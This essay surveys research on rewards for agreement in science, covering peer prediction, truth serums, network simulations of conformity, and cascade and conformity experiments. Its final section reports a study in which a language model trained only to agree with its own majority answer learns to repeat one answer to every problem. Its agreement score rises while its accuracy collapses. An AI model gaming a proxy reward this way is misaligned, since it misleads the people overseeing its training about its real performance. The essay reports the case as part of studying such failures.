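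A contest in which only the best forecaster wins has the opposite effect. Forecasters exaggerate their private evidence, because a correct forecast far from the accepted value has few rivals. Each forecast is less accurate than an honest one, but the average of many can be more accurate than the average of honest forecasts, which gives too much weight to what all the forecasters know. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the forecasting records available to them fit the contest model better than one in which forecasters want to look well informed.

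### Using peers' answers to reward honesty

Payments can depend on peers' answers and still make honesty the best strategy, although the matching model suggests that such payments should always be avoided. Economists and computer scientists have designed payments of this kind for questions whose true answers nobody can check.

The simplest scheme is output agreement, which gives two people the same task and pays them if their answers match. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, show that it leads participants to report what they know in common instead of what each privately believes. In the laboratory example, output agreement is the case r = 1, where everyone announces 100. They also show that no scheme can do much better without either a way to check answers or some restriction on what participants know.

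Under one such restriction, paying people simply for matching can lead them to report honestly. Suppose two referees each report whether they like or dislike a paper, and are paid if their reports match. According to *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025), honest reporting is an equilibrium if each referee, whichever opinion she holds, thinks the other probably shares it. For example, if half the papers sent to a journal are sound and each referee's impression is right 75% of the time, a referee who dislikes a paper expects a 63% chance that the other dislikes it too. If the other referee reports honestly, she is therefore more likely to be paid if she reports her dislike.

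If 80% of the papers are sound, the same referee thinks there is a 54% chance that the other will like the paper. Her own bad impression has raised the chance of a second bad opinion from 35% to 46%, but a good one is still more likely. Under plain matching, she will therefore say she likes the paper. Plain matching fails when one answer is already the favourite, and it suppresses the doubters' reports.

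Peer prediction corrects this. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed it for uses that include academic reviewing. The journal treats each referee's report as a forecast of the other's. If a referee says she likes the paper, the journal enters a forecast of 71% that the other referee will like it. If she says she dislikes it, the forecast is 54%. These are the probabilities that honest referees would hold. The journal then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by giving their true probability.

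Under one such rule, a referee pays the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting "like" as 1 and "dislike" as 0. A referee who dislikes the paper really does think there is a 54% chance that the other likes it. She pays 0.249 on average if she reports honestly and 0.280 if she pretends to like the paper, so she tells the truth even though she expects the other referee to disagree. The journal can multiply the charges if the difference is too small to make careful reading worthwhile.

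The journal needs to know in advance how many papers are sound and how reliable referees are. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a method that doesn't require this knowledge. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than people collectively predicted.

In a large group of referees who all read the same paper, someone who dislikes it expects 46% of the others to dislike it too, but she knows that those who like it will forecast only 29%, so she expects the average forecast to be about 37%. She therefore expects "dislike" to be more common than predicted and "like" to be less common, although she still expects most people to say "like". Someone who likes the paper can reason the same way and find that "like" is the better answer. People who know they are in the minority can therefore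 expect to earn more by answering honestly.

Both methods reward what an answer adds to the existing expectation, so an answer gains no advantage just by being popular. Informal rewards in science rarely work this way. A hiring committee that prefers candidates whose findings fit its own doesn't adjust for how many would have reported such findings anyway, so its preference is closer to output agreement.

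The methods also rely on strong assumptions about what people believe. In the example, all referees agree on how common sound papers are. If they don't, a referee who liked the paper and one who disliked it may have the same expectations about a third referee's report. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) argues that no payment based on that report could then lead both to tell the truth, because both would expect the same payment for each answer and so would give the same one.

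### Why blind agreement remains stable

Honesty is not the only equilibrium under these methods. Suppose all referees say they like every paper. Under peer prediction, a referee who expects this pays 0.083 if she also reports liking a paper and 0.216 if she reports disliking it, so she joins in. Honest referees pay 0.22 on average, so everyone also pays less under blind approval than under honesty.

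A comment under the blog post *pluralistic ignorance and bayesian truth serum* (2010) points out that under any scheme that scores people only on one another's reports, nobody has a reason to say what they really think if everyone expects everyone else to state a view that none of them holds. The comment includes Prelec's method among these schemes. Blind agreement is less tempting under that method, because it rewards answers that are more common than predicted, and an answer that everyone gives and everyone forecasts is only as common as predicted.

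Scientists could end up in such an equilibrium without conspiring, because an obvious cue is enough to coordinate them. Suppose half the papers have famous authors, fame is unrelated to soundness, and referees have come to approve papers by famous authors and reject the rest. Under peer prediction, each referee then pays 0.185 on average, less than the 0.22 for honest reports, and doesn't have to read the papers. A referee who reported her real opinion would pay more whenever it conflicted with the cue.

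The comment's argument does not cover schemes that also use outside evidence of the truth. If the journal repeated the experiments in a random sample of papers and gave the results enough weight in referees' scores, referees would no longer do best by simply approving papers by famous scientists. The journal would have to keep the sample secret until referees had submitted their reports. Otherwise, they could read the sampled papers carefully and judge the rest by the author's fame.

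## Simulated scientific communities with a reward for conformity

In the matching model, each laboratory reports only once. Real research goes on for years, and what scientists choose to test now determines what evidence they will have later. Philosophers study this process with simulations called network models of science, in which scientists gather evidence, share it with the colleagues they are linked to, and choose between theories. The economists Bala and Goyal published the basic version in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later adapted it to science.

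### The basic model

Suppose ten doctors can treat an illness in two ways. Treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 55%, but the doctors don't know this. Each starts with a rough opinion of both treatments, represented as an imaginary record of past cures and failures. In each round, a doctor gives five patients whichever treatment has the higher cure rate in her record. She then adds her own results, and those of the colleagues she is linked to, to the record. Her belief about each treatment is a beta distribution with parameters α and β, which exact Bayesian updating changes to α + s and β + n − s after s cures among n patients.

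A doctor might have seen treatment A cure two patients out of four and treatment B cure one out of three. She estimates the cure rates at 50% and 33%, so she uses A. If a colleague then cures four patients out of five with B, her record for B becomes five cures out of eight, or 63%. She will switch to B unless new results have raised her estimate for A just as high.

Doctors learn about a treatment only while they or their neighbours use it. If B happens to produce a run of poor results and everyone stops using it, nobody gets the new results that could reveal the mistake. The doctors therefore tend to end up agreeing, usually on B but sometimes on A, even without a reward for agreement.

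### Adding a reward for conformity

Weatherall and O’Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, gave each scientist an extra payoff for doing what her neighbours do. She values treatment A at

k(a − b) + α/(α + β),

where a is the number of neighbours who used A in the last round, b is the number who used B, and k is the value of matching one neighbour. The second term is her estimate of A's cure rate. She values B in the same way, with a and b swapped, and uses the treatment with the higher total. She still shares all her results and updates her beliefs correctly, so the reward affects only which treatment she uses.

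In total, the reward favours A by 2k(a − b). If k is 0.0005 and all nine of a doctor's neighbours use A, this is 0.009. A doctor who knew the true cure rates would still choose B, which is better by 0.05. If k is 0.1, a majority of one neighbour is worth 0.2, four times the real difference between the treatments. Nine neighbours who all use A are worth 1.8, which no belief about cure rates could outweigh.

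Weatherall and O'Connor ran about 10,000 simulations at each value of k, using random networks of ten scientists and the cure rates above. The whole group ended up using the better treatment in 96% of runs when k was 0.0005, and in 55% when k was 0.1. At the higher value, everyone ended up using the worse treatment in 44% of runs, and the group stayed split in the remaining 1%.

In both communities, all ten doctors end up using the same treatment in at least 99% of runs, so the communities would look almost the same to an outsider. But if the outsider starts out thinking the two treatments are equally likely to be better, the odds that the treatment all ten doctors use is the better one are 24 to 1 in the first community and only 5 to 4 in the second.

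When scientists care mostly about matching each other, the group settles on whichever option happens to be popular early on. With only two options, that is the better one about half the time, so success stays near 50%. Weatherall and O'Connor tested this explanation by adding more options, only one of which was better than the rest. At k = 0.5, groups found the best one 34% of the time with three options, 25% with four and 19% with five, about what random choice would achieve. Without the reward for conformity, they found it more than 88% of the time even with five.

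### When members privately know better

At k = 0.1, all ten scientists act alike in 99% of runs, but they all believe they are using the better treatment in only about 16%. In the rest, at least one scientist privately prefers the other treatment but doesn't use it. This resembles preference falsification, except that the scientists hide their views through what they do instead of what they say. A secret ballot would reveal the dissenters, but it might not settle which treatment is better, because if everyone adopted A early on, the dissenters' preference for B rests on a few early results.

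In some networks, everyone in a subgroup can know which treatment is better and still not use it. Suppose six doctors all work together and use A, while each has one outside contact who uses B. The contacts' results eventually convince all six that B is better. But each doctor has five neighbours using A and one using B, so with k at 0.1, conforming is worth 0.8 and switching to the better treatment is worth 0.05. Nobody switches, although all six would be better off if they switched together.

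Cliques can also keep a community permanently divided. Weatherall and O'Connor simulated two tightly connected groups joined by a single link. When conformity was strong enough, the groups settled on different treatments in 25% to 50% of runs. If one group uses treatment A and the other uses B, the better treatment, the linked scientist in the A group sees the results for B and learns that it is better. But she keeps using A to match her group, so she never produces results for B that the rest of her group could see.

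A ring, in which each scientist has two neighbours, does much better. A scientist at the border between users of A and users of B has one neighbour using each treatment, so the pressures to conform cancel out and she follows the evidence. At k = 0.1, rings settled on the better treatment 87% of the time. Adding one central scientist linked to everyone in the ring cut this to 57%, because the person with the most influence was also under the most pressure to conform.

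The reward does less damage when one treatment is much better than the other. With k at 0.01, nine neighbours who all use A give it an advantage of 0.18. A doctor who knew the true cure rates would still choose A if B cured 60% of patients, but not if it cured 70%. Larger differences also produce fewer misleading results. The damage depends on how much the person choosing has at stake. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that this may be why smallpox variolation, which protected people's own families, met less lasting resistance than Ignaz Semmelweis's handwashing, which protected only the doctors' patients.

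Conformity sometimes helps in this model. In a ring, it can cut the time the group takes to adopt the better treatment by a quarter or more, with little loss of accuracy, because scientists follow a neighbour who has switched before they are fully convinced. Weatherall and O'Connor also tried letting scientists occasionally ignore their neighbours and act on their own beliefs. In fully connected groups that did this often, strong conformity could improve the outcome because it kept minority views alive for longer in groups that might otherwise have agreed too soon on the worse treatment.

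### Why two other models are more favourable

Conformity often helps in an earlier model from Zollman's *Social structure and the effects of conformity* (2010). Each scientist receives one piece of private evidence, announces which of two theories it supports, and from then on adopts the view that most of her neighbours hold. Suppose eleven scientists start out like the independent judges in the first section, each right 60% of the time, and each counts everyone's opinion, including her own. After one round they all hold the majority view, which is right 75% of the time. Each scientist is now more accurate, but the majority view is only as accurate as it was before. If the scientists had each started out right only 40% of the time, as might happen with a new idea that most people distrust, conforming would have lowered their accuracy to 25%.

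Zollman's result differs from Weatherall and O'Connor's because of two assumptions. The scientists in his model can't see one another's data, so copying opinions is the only way to combine their evidence. They also gather all their evidence before they start to conform, so conformity can't stop anyone from collecting it. Zollman adds that even when conformity is harmful, some ways of reducing it don't help.

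The second model is from *Truth and Conformity on Networks* (Mohseni and Williams, 2021). In each round, one scientist receives new private evidence and states an opinion, balancing what she believes against a wish to agree with her neighbours' earlier statements. The others don't know how conformist she is, but they take her possible conformity into account when they update their beliefs. Mohseni and Williams prove that the community's beliefs always become accurate in the long run.

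A simplified example shows how listeners can make this allowance. Suppose half of all scientists repeat their neighbours' view, while the other half honestly state a view that is right 70% of the time. A statement against the neighbours must be honest, so it multiplies the odds on the view it supports by 0.7/0.3, or 2.3. A statement that agrees with them might be conformity, so it multiplies the odds by only 0.85/0.65, or 1.3. About three agreeing statements therefore balance one dissent. Agreement still carries some information, so beliefs keep improving as long as new evidence comes in.

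In Mohseni and Williams's model, scientists keep receiving new evidence whatever anyone says. Weatherall and O'Connor's doctors get evidence about B only if somebody uses B. The models therefore disagree largely because conformity can cut off the supply of evidence in one but not in the other. It probably can't in a field where everyone analyses the same public stream of observations, but it can where each experiment needs someone willing to run it. Even with a steady supply of evidence, the long-run result may take a while to appear. Mohseni and Williams also find that, in the short run, ring networks do well and opinions are least informative in networks where everyone is linked only to one central person.

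### Agents that learn how much to conform

In all these models, researchers decide in advance how the simulated scientists respond to one another. In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train software agents, which developed their own rules by trial and error.

The agents try to identify a hidden answer, 0 or 1, and some receive a noisy private clue. In each of 20 rounds, every agent sees its neighbours' latest guesses and then guesses 0 or 1, or abstains. A right guess earns 0.1, a wrong guess loses 0.2 and abstaining earns nothing. Matching or contradicting neighbours is scored on the same scale, and a weight sets how much of the total reward depends on truth rather than matching. The researchers also swapped the labels 0 and 1 at random for each agent. Otherwise the agents could have agreed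 on a default answer before seeing any evidence, as the referees in the previous section could agree to approve famous authors.

Seier and colleagues used three real networks: 1,000 users of the social-media site Bluesky, 475 accounts from the US Congress on Twitter (now X), and 37 Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, linked when they came within two metres of each other. Accuracy dropped sharply on the Bluesky network once matching made up more than about 70% of the reward, and on the Congress network once it made up more than about 55%. Beyond those points, both large networks were less accurate than the Hadza one, although the Bluesky agents had roughly four times as many private clues in total. Seier and colleagues suggest that agents without clues guess immediately to match others, and that in a large network these uninformed guesses drown out the informed ones.

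Some agents also gave answers that contradicted their own best estimates. The researchers trained a separate readout to recover each agent's estimate of the truth from its internal state, and counted an agent as dishonest if its answer was the opposite of that estimate. Dishonesty was more common in the large networks when the reward gave a high weight to matching. In one run on the Congress network, most agents in one cluster had identified the right answer but gave the wrong one.

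In the Hadza network, by contrast, some reward for matching increased the number of correct guesses partway through a run. This gain depends on the scoring. The penalty for a wrong guess is twice the reward for a right one, so an agent that cares only about truth should abstain unless it is at least two-thirds sure. A reward for matching encourages less certain agents to guess, and many of them guess correctly. The truth-seeking agents tended to be accurate when they did guess, so the increase in correct guesses does not necessarily mean that the group's judgement improved.

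Seier and colleagues found that the model best reproduced which Bluesky users pay attention to which others when matching had a weight of 80%. At that weight, the simulated network is past its drop in accuracy. But the comparison used patterns of "likes" and did not measure the accuracy of anyone's beliefs, and the model reproduced the same kind of pattern in Congress poorly.

### Promoting people who agree

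Promotion can also reward agreement, even if no scientist changes her views to earn it. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, model a field divided between two paradigms, or broad frameworks for doing research, one of which describes the world better. Tenured scientists train students, who keep their teacher's paradigm for life. A randomly chosen tenured scientist then decides whether each student gets tenure.

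Students in the better paradigm produce better work on average, so impartial judges would reject fewer of them. The difference between the two paradigms' rejection rates under impartial judges is g. When g is small, the field is bad at telling good theories from bad ones, and Akerlof and Michaillat say it has low power. Real judges also slightly favour their own side, with a bias of strength ε. Judges from the worse paradigm reject the better paradigm's students, and accept their own, (1 + ε) times as often as an impartial judge would. Judges from the better paradigm reject their own students, and accept the worse paradigm's, (1 − ε) times as often as an impartial judge would.

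Without bias, the better paradigm always wins in the end, however small g is. With bias, the worse paradigm can win if

g < ε/(1 + ε),

and it does win if the better paradigm's share of tenured scientists starts below

½ × [1 − g/(ε(1 − g))].

Suppose impartial judges would reject 50% of the better paradigm's students and 55% of the other's, and that ε is 0.1. If only 10% of tenured scientists follow the better paradigm, nine judges in ten are biased against it. Its students then get tenure 46% of the time and the other paradigm's students 49% of the time, so its share shrinks. Judges who favor it become rarer, and eventually it dies out. The table gives the starting share that the better paradigm must exceed to win.

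| Difference in rejection rates (g) | Share needed when ε = 0.05 | Share needed when ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 40% | 45% |
| 2 points | 30% | 40% |
| 5 points | Any | 24% |
| 10 points | Any | Any |

A new theory usually starts with few supporters, so when evidence is weak, even a small bias could block it. Better tests can reverse this while the theory still has some supporters. In the example with a 10% share, the better paradigm starts to gain supporters once g rises above about 7.4 percentage points.

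Both sides are equally biased in this model, and the worse side wins only because it has more judges. Akerlof and Michaillat compare this to experiments in which two species of flour beetle shared a jar. Each species ate the other's eggs more readily than its own, and the one better suited to the jar didn't always survive. Akerlof and Michaillat report that the worse side can also win when committees decide on tenure, when the better side is more biased, or when the better side trains more students.

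The students never adjust their views to please a judge. If they could choose a paradigm to help their careers, they would join whichever one offered the better chance of tenure, and that paradigm would win sooner.

A field can have low power because it lacks good evidence or because it ignores good evidence when promoting people. Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate the second problem with radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation for breast cancer. In 1961 the surgeon George Crile published figures suggesting that it saved no more lives than smaller operations. Radical mastectomy still made up 86% of surgical treatments for the disease in 1968, and a randomised trial didn't confirm his finding until 1981. Surgeons had qualified by showing that they could perform the operation, whatever the evidence about its benefits. The case fits the model, but it doesn't show that a preference for like-minded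 candidates was the cause. Surgeons distrusted statistics as a guide to treating individual patients, and that alone might have been enough to delay the change.

In *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, a shorter account of the model, Michaillat points to fields where strong tests are hard to devise. Anthropologists study small populations, and macroeconomists can't run experiments on whole countries.

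### Copying theories that look successful

Scientists may also converge because they copy whatever seems to work. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, simulated this in 2,301 communities of 20 to 200 scientists. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network fitted to her data. Scientists whose theories fit badly copy parts of other scientists' theories, and a setting controls how strongly they prefer theories that seem to fit best. These scientists herd without being rewarded for agreement itself.

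Theories looked better than they were even when nobody copied, because scientists judged them on the limited data they had collected. The gap between how good theories looked and how good they were was wider in communities that strongly preferred successful-looking theories. Where this preference was stronger, the worst quarter of theories tended to be better (a correlation of 0.36), but the best quarter tended to be worse (−0.57), and the average hardly changed (−0.05). Copying got rid of bad theories, but it also left scientists who studied the same phenomena with very similar predictions, and so with fewer starting points for finding better theories.

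Louis and Dubova then used an optimisation program to search for the habits that would make the community's theories look most successful. The search led to strong copying and the most flexible theories allowed, and actual performance fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, with apparent success as the proxy. A real field might therefore lose its best theories in this way even if it doesn't reward agreement.

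### Mixed groups

If conformity comes from wanting the approval of people like oneself, a more varied community might weaken it. Fazelpour and Steel (2022), in *Diversity, Trust and Conformity*, tested this idea in a network model with two social groups whose members are equally competent. A scientist values option A at

(1 − κ) × (her estimate of A's success rate) + κ × (the share of her community that belongs to her own group and chose A),

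where κ is the strength of conformity and her community consists of herself and her neighbours. Members of the other group put no pressure on her, but they count towards the size of the community, so their presence dilutes the pressure from her own group. Fazelpour and Steel based this assumption on experiments in which people conformed less when outsiders were present.

In the simulation, one option succeeds 50% of the time and the other 51%. Suppose all ten scientists are linked and have so far chosen the worse option. If they all belong to one group, a scientist who knew the true rates would switch to the better option only if κ were below about 0.01. If they were split into two groups of five, the threshold would be about 0.02.

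Rewarding conformity reduced success in every kind of simulated community. When the reward was small, mixed communities did better than uniform ones, and even one outsider helped. When the reward was larger, mixed communities did worse, because the two groups tended to settle on different options and stay there.

A separate simulation modeled trust instead of approval. When members of each group slightly discounted the other group's data, fully connected communities reached the right answer more often, because a misleading result no longer convinced everyone at once. Communities with severe distrust were less successful than those with complete trust.

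### How far the results depend on the settings

Zollman's early work shows how easy it is to read too much into a network model. In 2007 he found that sparsely connected communities were more likely to reach the truth than fully connected ones, because misleading results spread less easily. Other philosophers cited this as a reason scientists might benefit from communicating less. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations across a wider range of settings. With ten scientists, a ring's advantage over a full network fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time instead of Zollman's 50.1%, and it vanished at 52.5%. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, rings found the better option in 100% of runs and full networks in 99%, but rings averaged 1,977 rounds and full networks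 20.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that such models provide "how-potentially" stories, showing effects that might occur in real communities and deserve further study, especially if they survive changes to the model. The harm from conformity survives such changes better than the benefit of sparse networks does. Weatherall and O'Connor found this harm across nearly all their settings, and it hardly mattered whether the reward depended on the number or the share of neighbours who agreed. Fazelpour and Steel also found it, using a different formula.

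Fazelpour and Steel argue, however, that a good model should produce an effect under the conditions in which experiments on people produce it, and not under others. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, conformity does less damage when the choice matters more, which counts in the model's favour by that standard.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The fall from 96% to 55% occurs when the reward for matching one extra neighbour outweighs the whole difference between the treatments. Weatherall and O'Connor chose their values of k to cover a range and did not estimate k for any real field. Their simulated scientists also never gain by differing from their neighbours, whereas real scientists can become famous for it.

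Most of these models also reduce a theory to a success rate or a yes-or-no answer. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) have begun to simulate agents that hold several rival theories at once and can share either their predictions or their support for each theory. Their model doesn't yet include a reward for conformity.

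## Experiments that reward agreement directly

In the simulations of the last section, a programmer decided how much the scientists valued conformity. Experimenters can instead pay real people to agree and see what they do. The cleanest design keeps the task the same and changes only the pay. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, did this with a guessing game that the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had devised to test whether cascades happen in practice.

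### The urn game

In Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), the experimenter secretly picks one of two urns, each equally likely. One holds two light balls and one dark ball, and the other holds two dark balls and one light. Each volunteer in turn draws a ball, looks at it in private, puts it back and tells the group which urn she thinks it came from. A volunteer who names the right urn earns a fixed sum. Each draw points to the right urn two times in three, so the game matches the earlier example of laboratories choosing between two methods.

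Anderson and Holt found cascades in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier announcements were lopsided enough to start one, even though nobody earned anything by agreeing. The volunteers did not follow the theory perfectly. In later experiments with longer queues, cascades often broke because many people trusted their own draw more than they should according to the theory.

Hung and Plott ran the game under three pay rules. Under the first, as in the original, each person earned money if her own announcement was right. Under the second, everyone's pay depended on whether the majority of announcements was right. Under the third, each person earned some money for being right but more for matching the majority. Hung and Plott based this third rule on proceedings in which people have a reason to match their reports to other people's. The young referee in the first section is in roughly that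 position.

Cascades formed when participants were paid for their own correct answers, as Anderson and Holt had found. Cascades were sharply reduced when participants were paid for the majority being correct. They were again substantial when participants were paid mainly for matching the majority.

A game with nine players shows why the pay should matter so much. The figures in the table are calculated, not experimental, and assume that players reason perfectly and expect the others to do the same.

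| Pay is for | What each player does | A typical player is right | The majority is right | All nine agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being right oneself | Follows her own draw until one urn is two announcements ahead, then copies | 75% | 79% | 56% |
| A correct majority | Announces her own draw | 67% | 86% | 3% |
| Mainly matching the majority | Copies the first player | 67% | 67% | 100% |

The group does best when players are paid for the group's answer, although each player is right less often than when paid for their own. Players paid for their own answers use the others' information without revealing their own, while those paid for the group's answer share what they know, and the vote combines it.

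Under the third rule, the whole group's announcements depend on the first player's draw. Suppose the first player announces the light urn and the second draws a dark ball. The two draws cancel, so she thinks each urn is equally likely. If she cared only about being right, she could announce either. But she expects the rest to follow the first player, so even a small bonus for matching makes her announce the light urn too. The third player then learns nothing from her announcement, so he is in the same position she was, as is every player after him.

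Counting cascades cannot show how much damage the reward for agreement adds, because cascades also form when people are paid only to be right. Under the third rule, however, a cascade could start after a single announcement, and new evidence could not make dissent worthwhile, because matching earned more than being right.

### Why paying for a correct majority brings out private evidence

In the group of nine, the first two players have announced the light urn and the third has drawn a dark ball. The odds are still 2 to 1 on the light urn, so if the third player is paid for her own answer, she should copy them.

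If she is paid when the majority is correct, her announcement affects her pay only if the other eight split four to four. Two of them have already announced the light urn, so this happens if exactly two of the six still to come do the same. If the others all announce their own draws, a four-to-four split means their evidence cancels out, and her own ball is the only remaining evidence. Her ball is dark, so she should announce the dark urn.

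Her vote is decisive and the dark urn is the right one with probability 80/729, and her vote is decisive and the light urn is right with probability 40/729. Announcing the dark urn rather than the light one therefore raises the chance of a correct majority by the difference, 40/729, or about 5 percentage points, even though she thinks her announcement is probably wrong.

The Noisy Channel's blog post *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012) suggests a more extreme version, in which everyone's pay depends only on whether the last person's guess is right. Everyone else then does best to ignore earlier guesses, and the last person goes with the majority. In the group of nine, the last guess would be right 86% of the time, the same as the majority vote.

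These arguments depend on what people expect of one another. If the third player thinks that everyone after her will follow the first two whatever she says, her announcement can't change the majority, so she gains nothing by revealing her draw. *Herding with Collective Preferences* (Ali and Kartik, 2011) proves that this kind of herding can be an equilibrium in a broad class of situations where people also want others to choose correctly. In this equilibrium, people behave exactly as if they cared only about their own choice. Some kinds of election are known to have other equilibria that use the group's information much better. Theory therefore allows both outcomes under majority pay, and the experiment showed that volunteers moved far towards the better one.

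*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared mock juries whose members voted in turn with juries whose members voted at the same time. In the theory it tested, jurors care about the verdict, and voting in turn need not waste any evidence. Yet jurors were more likely to vote guilty when they voted in turn, whatever their private evidence suggested. Wrongful convictions were extremely rare, and all of them happened in juries that voted in turn.

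Majority pay would also be hard to use in a large scientific field. Scientists have to work for their evidence, while players in the urn game are simply given it, and a scientist has little reason to do that work if her vote almost never decides the result. When everyone votes by their own draw, a player's vote is decisive about 17% of the time in a group of nine, but only about once in 4,500 questions in a group of 101. Paying for the group's success encourages people to share evidence they already have, but it does much less to encourage them to collect it.

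### When pay for accuracy increases conformity

The urn game has only two answers and a known probability for each draw, but Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern when groups estimated quantities. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, they paid some people for their own accuracy and others for their group's, and varied whether people could see one another's estimates.

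People who could see the others' estimates and earned money for their own accuracy moved their estimates towards the group's average. The estimates became less varied, and the group as a whole became less accurate. When pay depended on the group's performance, the variety of opinions and the group's accuracy increased.

Moving towards the average is sensible for someone who is paid for her own accuracy, because an average usually beats a single guess. It need not harm the group. If five people guess 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, and each moves halfway to the average, the average is still 100. But if they all move halfway towards the first number they hear, and that number is 60, the average falls to 80. Convergence makes the group's estimate worse when some people's opinions have more influence than others', which is hard to avoid when people speak at different times or with different degrees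 of confidence. A field could therefore lose accuracy this way even if it rewarded each scientist only for her own correct results.

Pay for accuracy seems to weaken or strengthen conformity depending on how hard the question is. The psychologists Robert Baron, Joseph Vandello and Bethany Brunsman showed this in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* (1996), with a variation on Solomon Asch's experiments, in which a group of actors gives an obviously wrong answer. Their volunteers saw a picture of a culprit and then tried to pick him out of a line-up, after actors posing as volunteers had agreed on the wrong man. The researchers made the task easy or hard by changing how long people could look. They told some volunteers that the study was only a preliminary trial, and others that the police and courts would use the test and that the most accurate volunteers would win money.

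| | Followed the wrong answer when little was at stake | Followed it when accuracy mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 33% | 16% |
| Hard task | 35% | 51% |

At low stakes, people conformed about equally often on both tasks, but apparently for different reasons. On the easy task, most of them could see who the culprit was and probably went along with the group to avoid awkwardness. A reason to be accurate outweighed that wish about half the time. On the hard task, they were unsure and the others' answers looked like useful evidence, so they relied on those answers more when they cared more about being right.

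The experiment changed the money and the importance of the task together, so it can't show which of them mattered. But it suggests a way to tell the two kinds of conformity apart. People who conform less when the reward for accuracy rises were probably conforming for approval, while those who conform more were probably using the others as a source of information. Most research questions are hard, since scientists seldom spend long on questions they can settle at a glance. A stronger reward for accuracy might therefore increase herding in science, at least where scientists can see their colleagues' conclusions but not the evidence behind them.

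### Hoping to be chosen and fearing to be chosen

In these experiments, a fixed formula determined the pay. Scientists more often depend on the judgement of a person, such as a department head who decides whom to promote or whose contract to end. Fabian Dvorak, Urs Fischbacher and Katrin Schmelz studied this situation in *Strategic Conformity or Anti-Conformity to Avoid Punishment and Attract Reward*. Participants knew that an evaluator would see their choices and single out one of them, for a reward in one condition and for a punishment in the other.

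The choices concerned facts, taste and creativity. To measure conformity, the researchers used each person's other choices to work out what she would have chosen without any influence. Someone who prefers one picture to a second, and the second to a third, should also prefer the first to the third. If she chooses the third over the first after seeing that others did, she has probably conformed.

The prospect of punishment made people conform more, and the prospect of reward made them conform less. In some circumstances, people who hoped for a reward deliberately chose differently from the others. This fits a simple strategy of blending in when attention is dangerous and standing out when it is valuable.

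The evaluators, however, paid much more attention to how similar a person's choices were to their own than to whether the person stood out. In science, a student whose supervisor holds an unusual view may therefore gain by disagreeing with the rest of the field. A field with many such supervisors could stay varied even though each of them favours people who agree with them. But if the same few people evaluate everyone, that preference would push the whole field towards their views.

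The result also suggests that the form of a reward matters, not just its size. Winning a prize for the best discovery and losing a job may both amount to a year's salary, but only the threat of losing the job gives a cautious person a reason to avoid notice. In fields with both, established scientists could take risks while those on short contracts stay close to the accepted view. The experiment did not test this, and its participants had much less to lose than a scientist without a permanent post.

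### Paying for honesty and getting blind agreement

Under peer prediction, honesty and blind agreement can both be equilibria. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Xi Alice Gao, Andrew Mao, Yiling Chen and Ryan Adams tested which one people would choose.

Gao and colleagues recruited players online for a Halloween-themed game. Each player privately saw one of two kinds of sweet, which gave a clue to what the others had seen, and reported which kind it was. A peer-prediction formula set the pay. The same players met over many rounds, so they could learn from one another's behaviour. They could also ignore what they saw and report the same kind of sweet every time. The researchers used a statistical model to infer each player's changing strategy from the sequence of her reports.

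Players coordinated on uninformative answers, and honesty did not seem the natural choice to them, even in versions of the game where the researchers had removed some of the uninformative equilibria or made them unattractive. In a comparison group whose pay did not depend on other people's reports, most players told the truth consistently, so the payment meant to encourage honesty produced less of it than no incentive did.

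The comparison is somewhat unfair to peer prediction, because the players had already seen the sweet, so telling the truth took no effort. The scheme is meant for tasks such as refereeing, where an honest report takes hours and a person on fixed pay may not bother. Gao and colleagues limit their warning to cases where honest reporting takes about as much effort as strategic reporting. Many of the small judgements scientists make about one another's work are like this, such as whether they personally believe a result. For those, simply asking, with no reward, may work better than a clever payment scheme.

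### Language models rewarded only for agreement

A computer program can be trained with agreement as its only reward, whereas people always bring other motives into the laboratory, such as a dislike of lying or a wish to look clever. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model specialised in mathematics this way. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a program found the most common final answer. Solutions with that answer earned a reward of 1, and all others earned 0. Training then made the rewarded kinds of solution more likely. It never used the true answers.

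At first this worked about as well as training with true answers. On two of the three collections of problems used for training, the model's accuracy on new problems reached the same peak under both rewards. On the third, which had 17,398 mostly competition problems, accuracy under the agreement reward initially rose at a similar rate, to about double that of the untrained model. It peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on true answers continued to improve slowly. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the other collections when training ran longer.

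The early gains arise for the same reason that Condorcet's theorem holds. Suppose the model solves a problem correctly 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers. The right answer is then the most common one, so rewarding agreement with the most common answer trains the model to give the right answer more often.

The collapse coincided with a sudden jump in agreement. The researchers read the model's solutions and found nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. Repeating one answer earns the maximum reward, since 32 identical answers always agree, and it is easier to learn than mathematics. Accuracy had risen along with agreement in the early phase, so someone who watched only the agreement score would have thought the model was doing better than ever.

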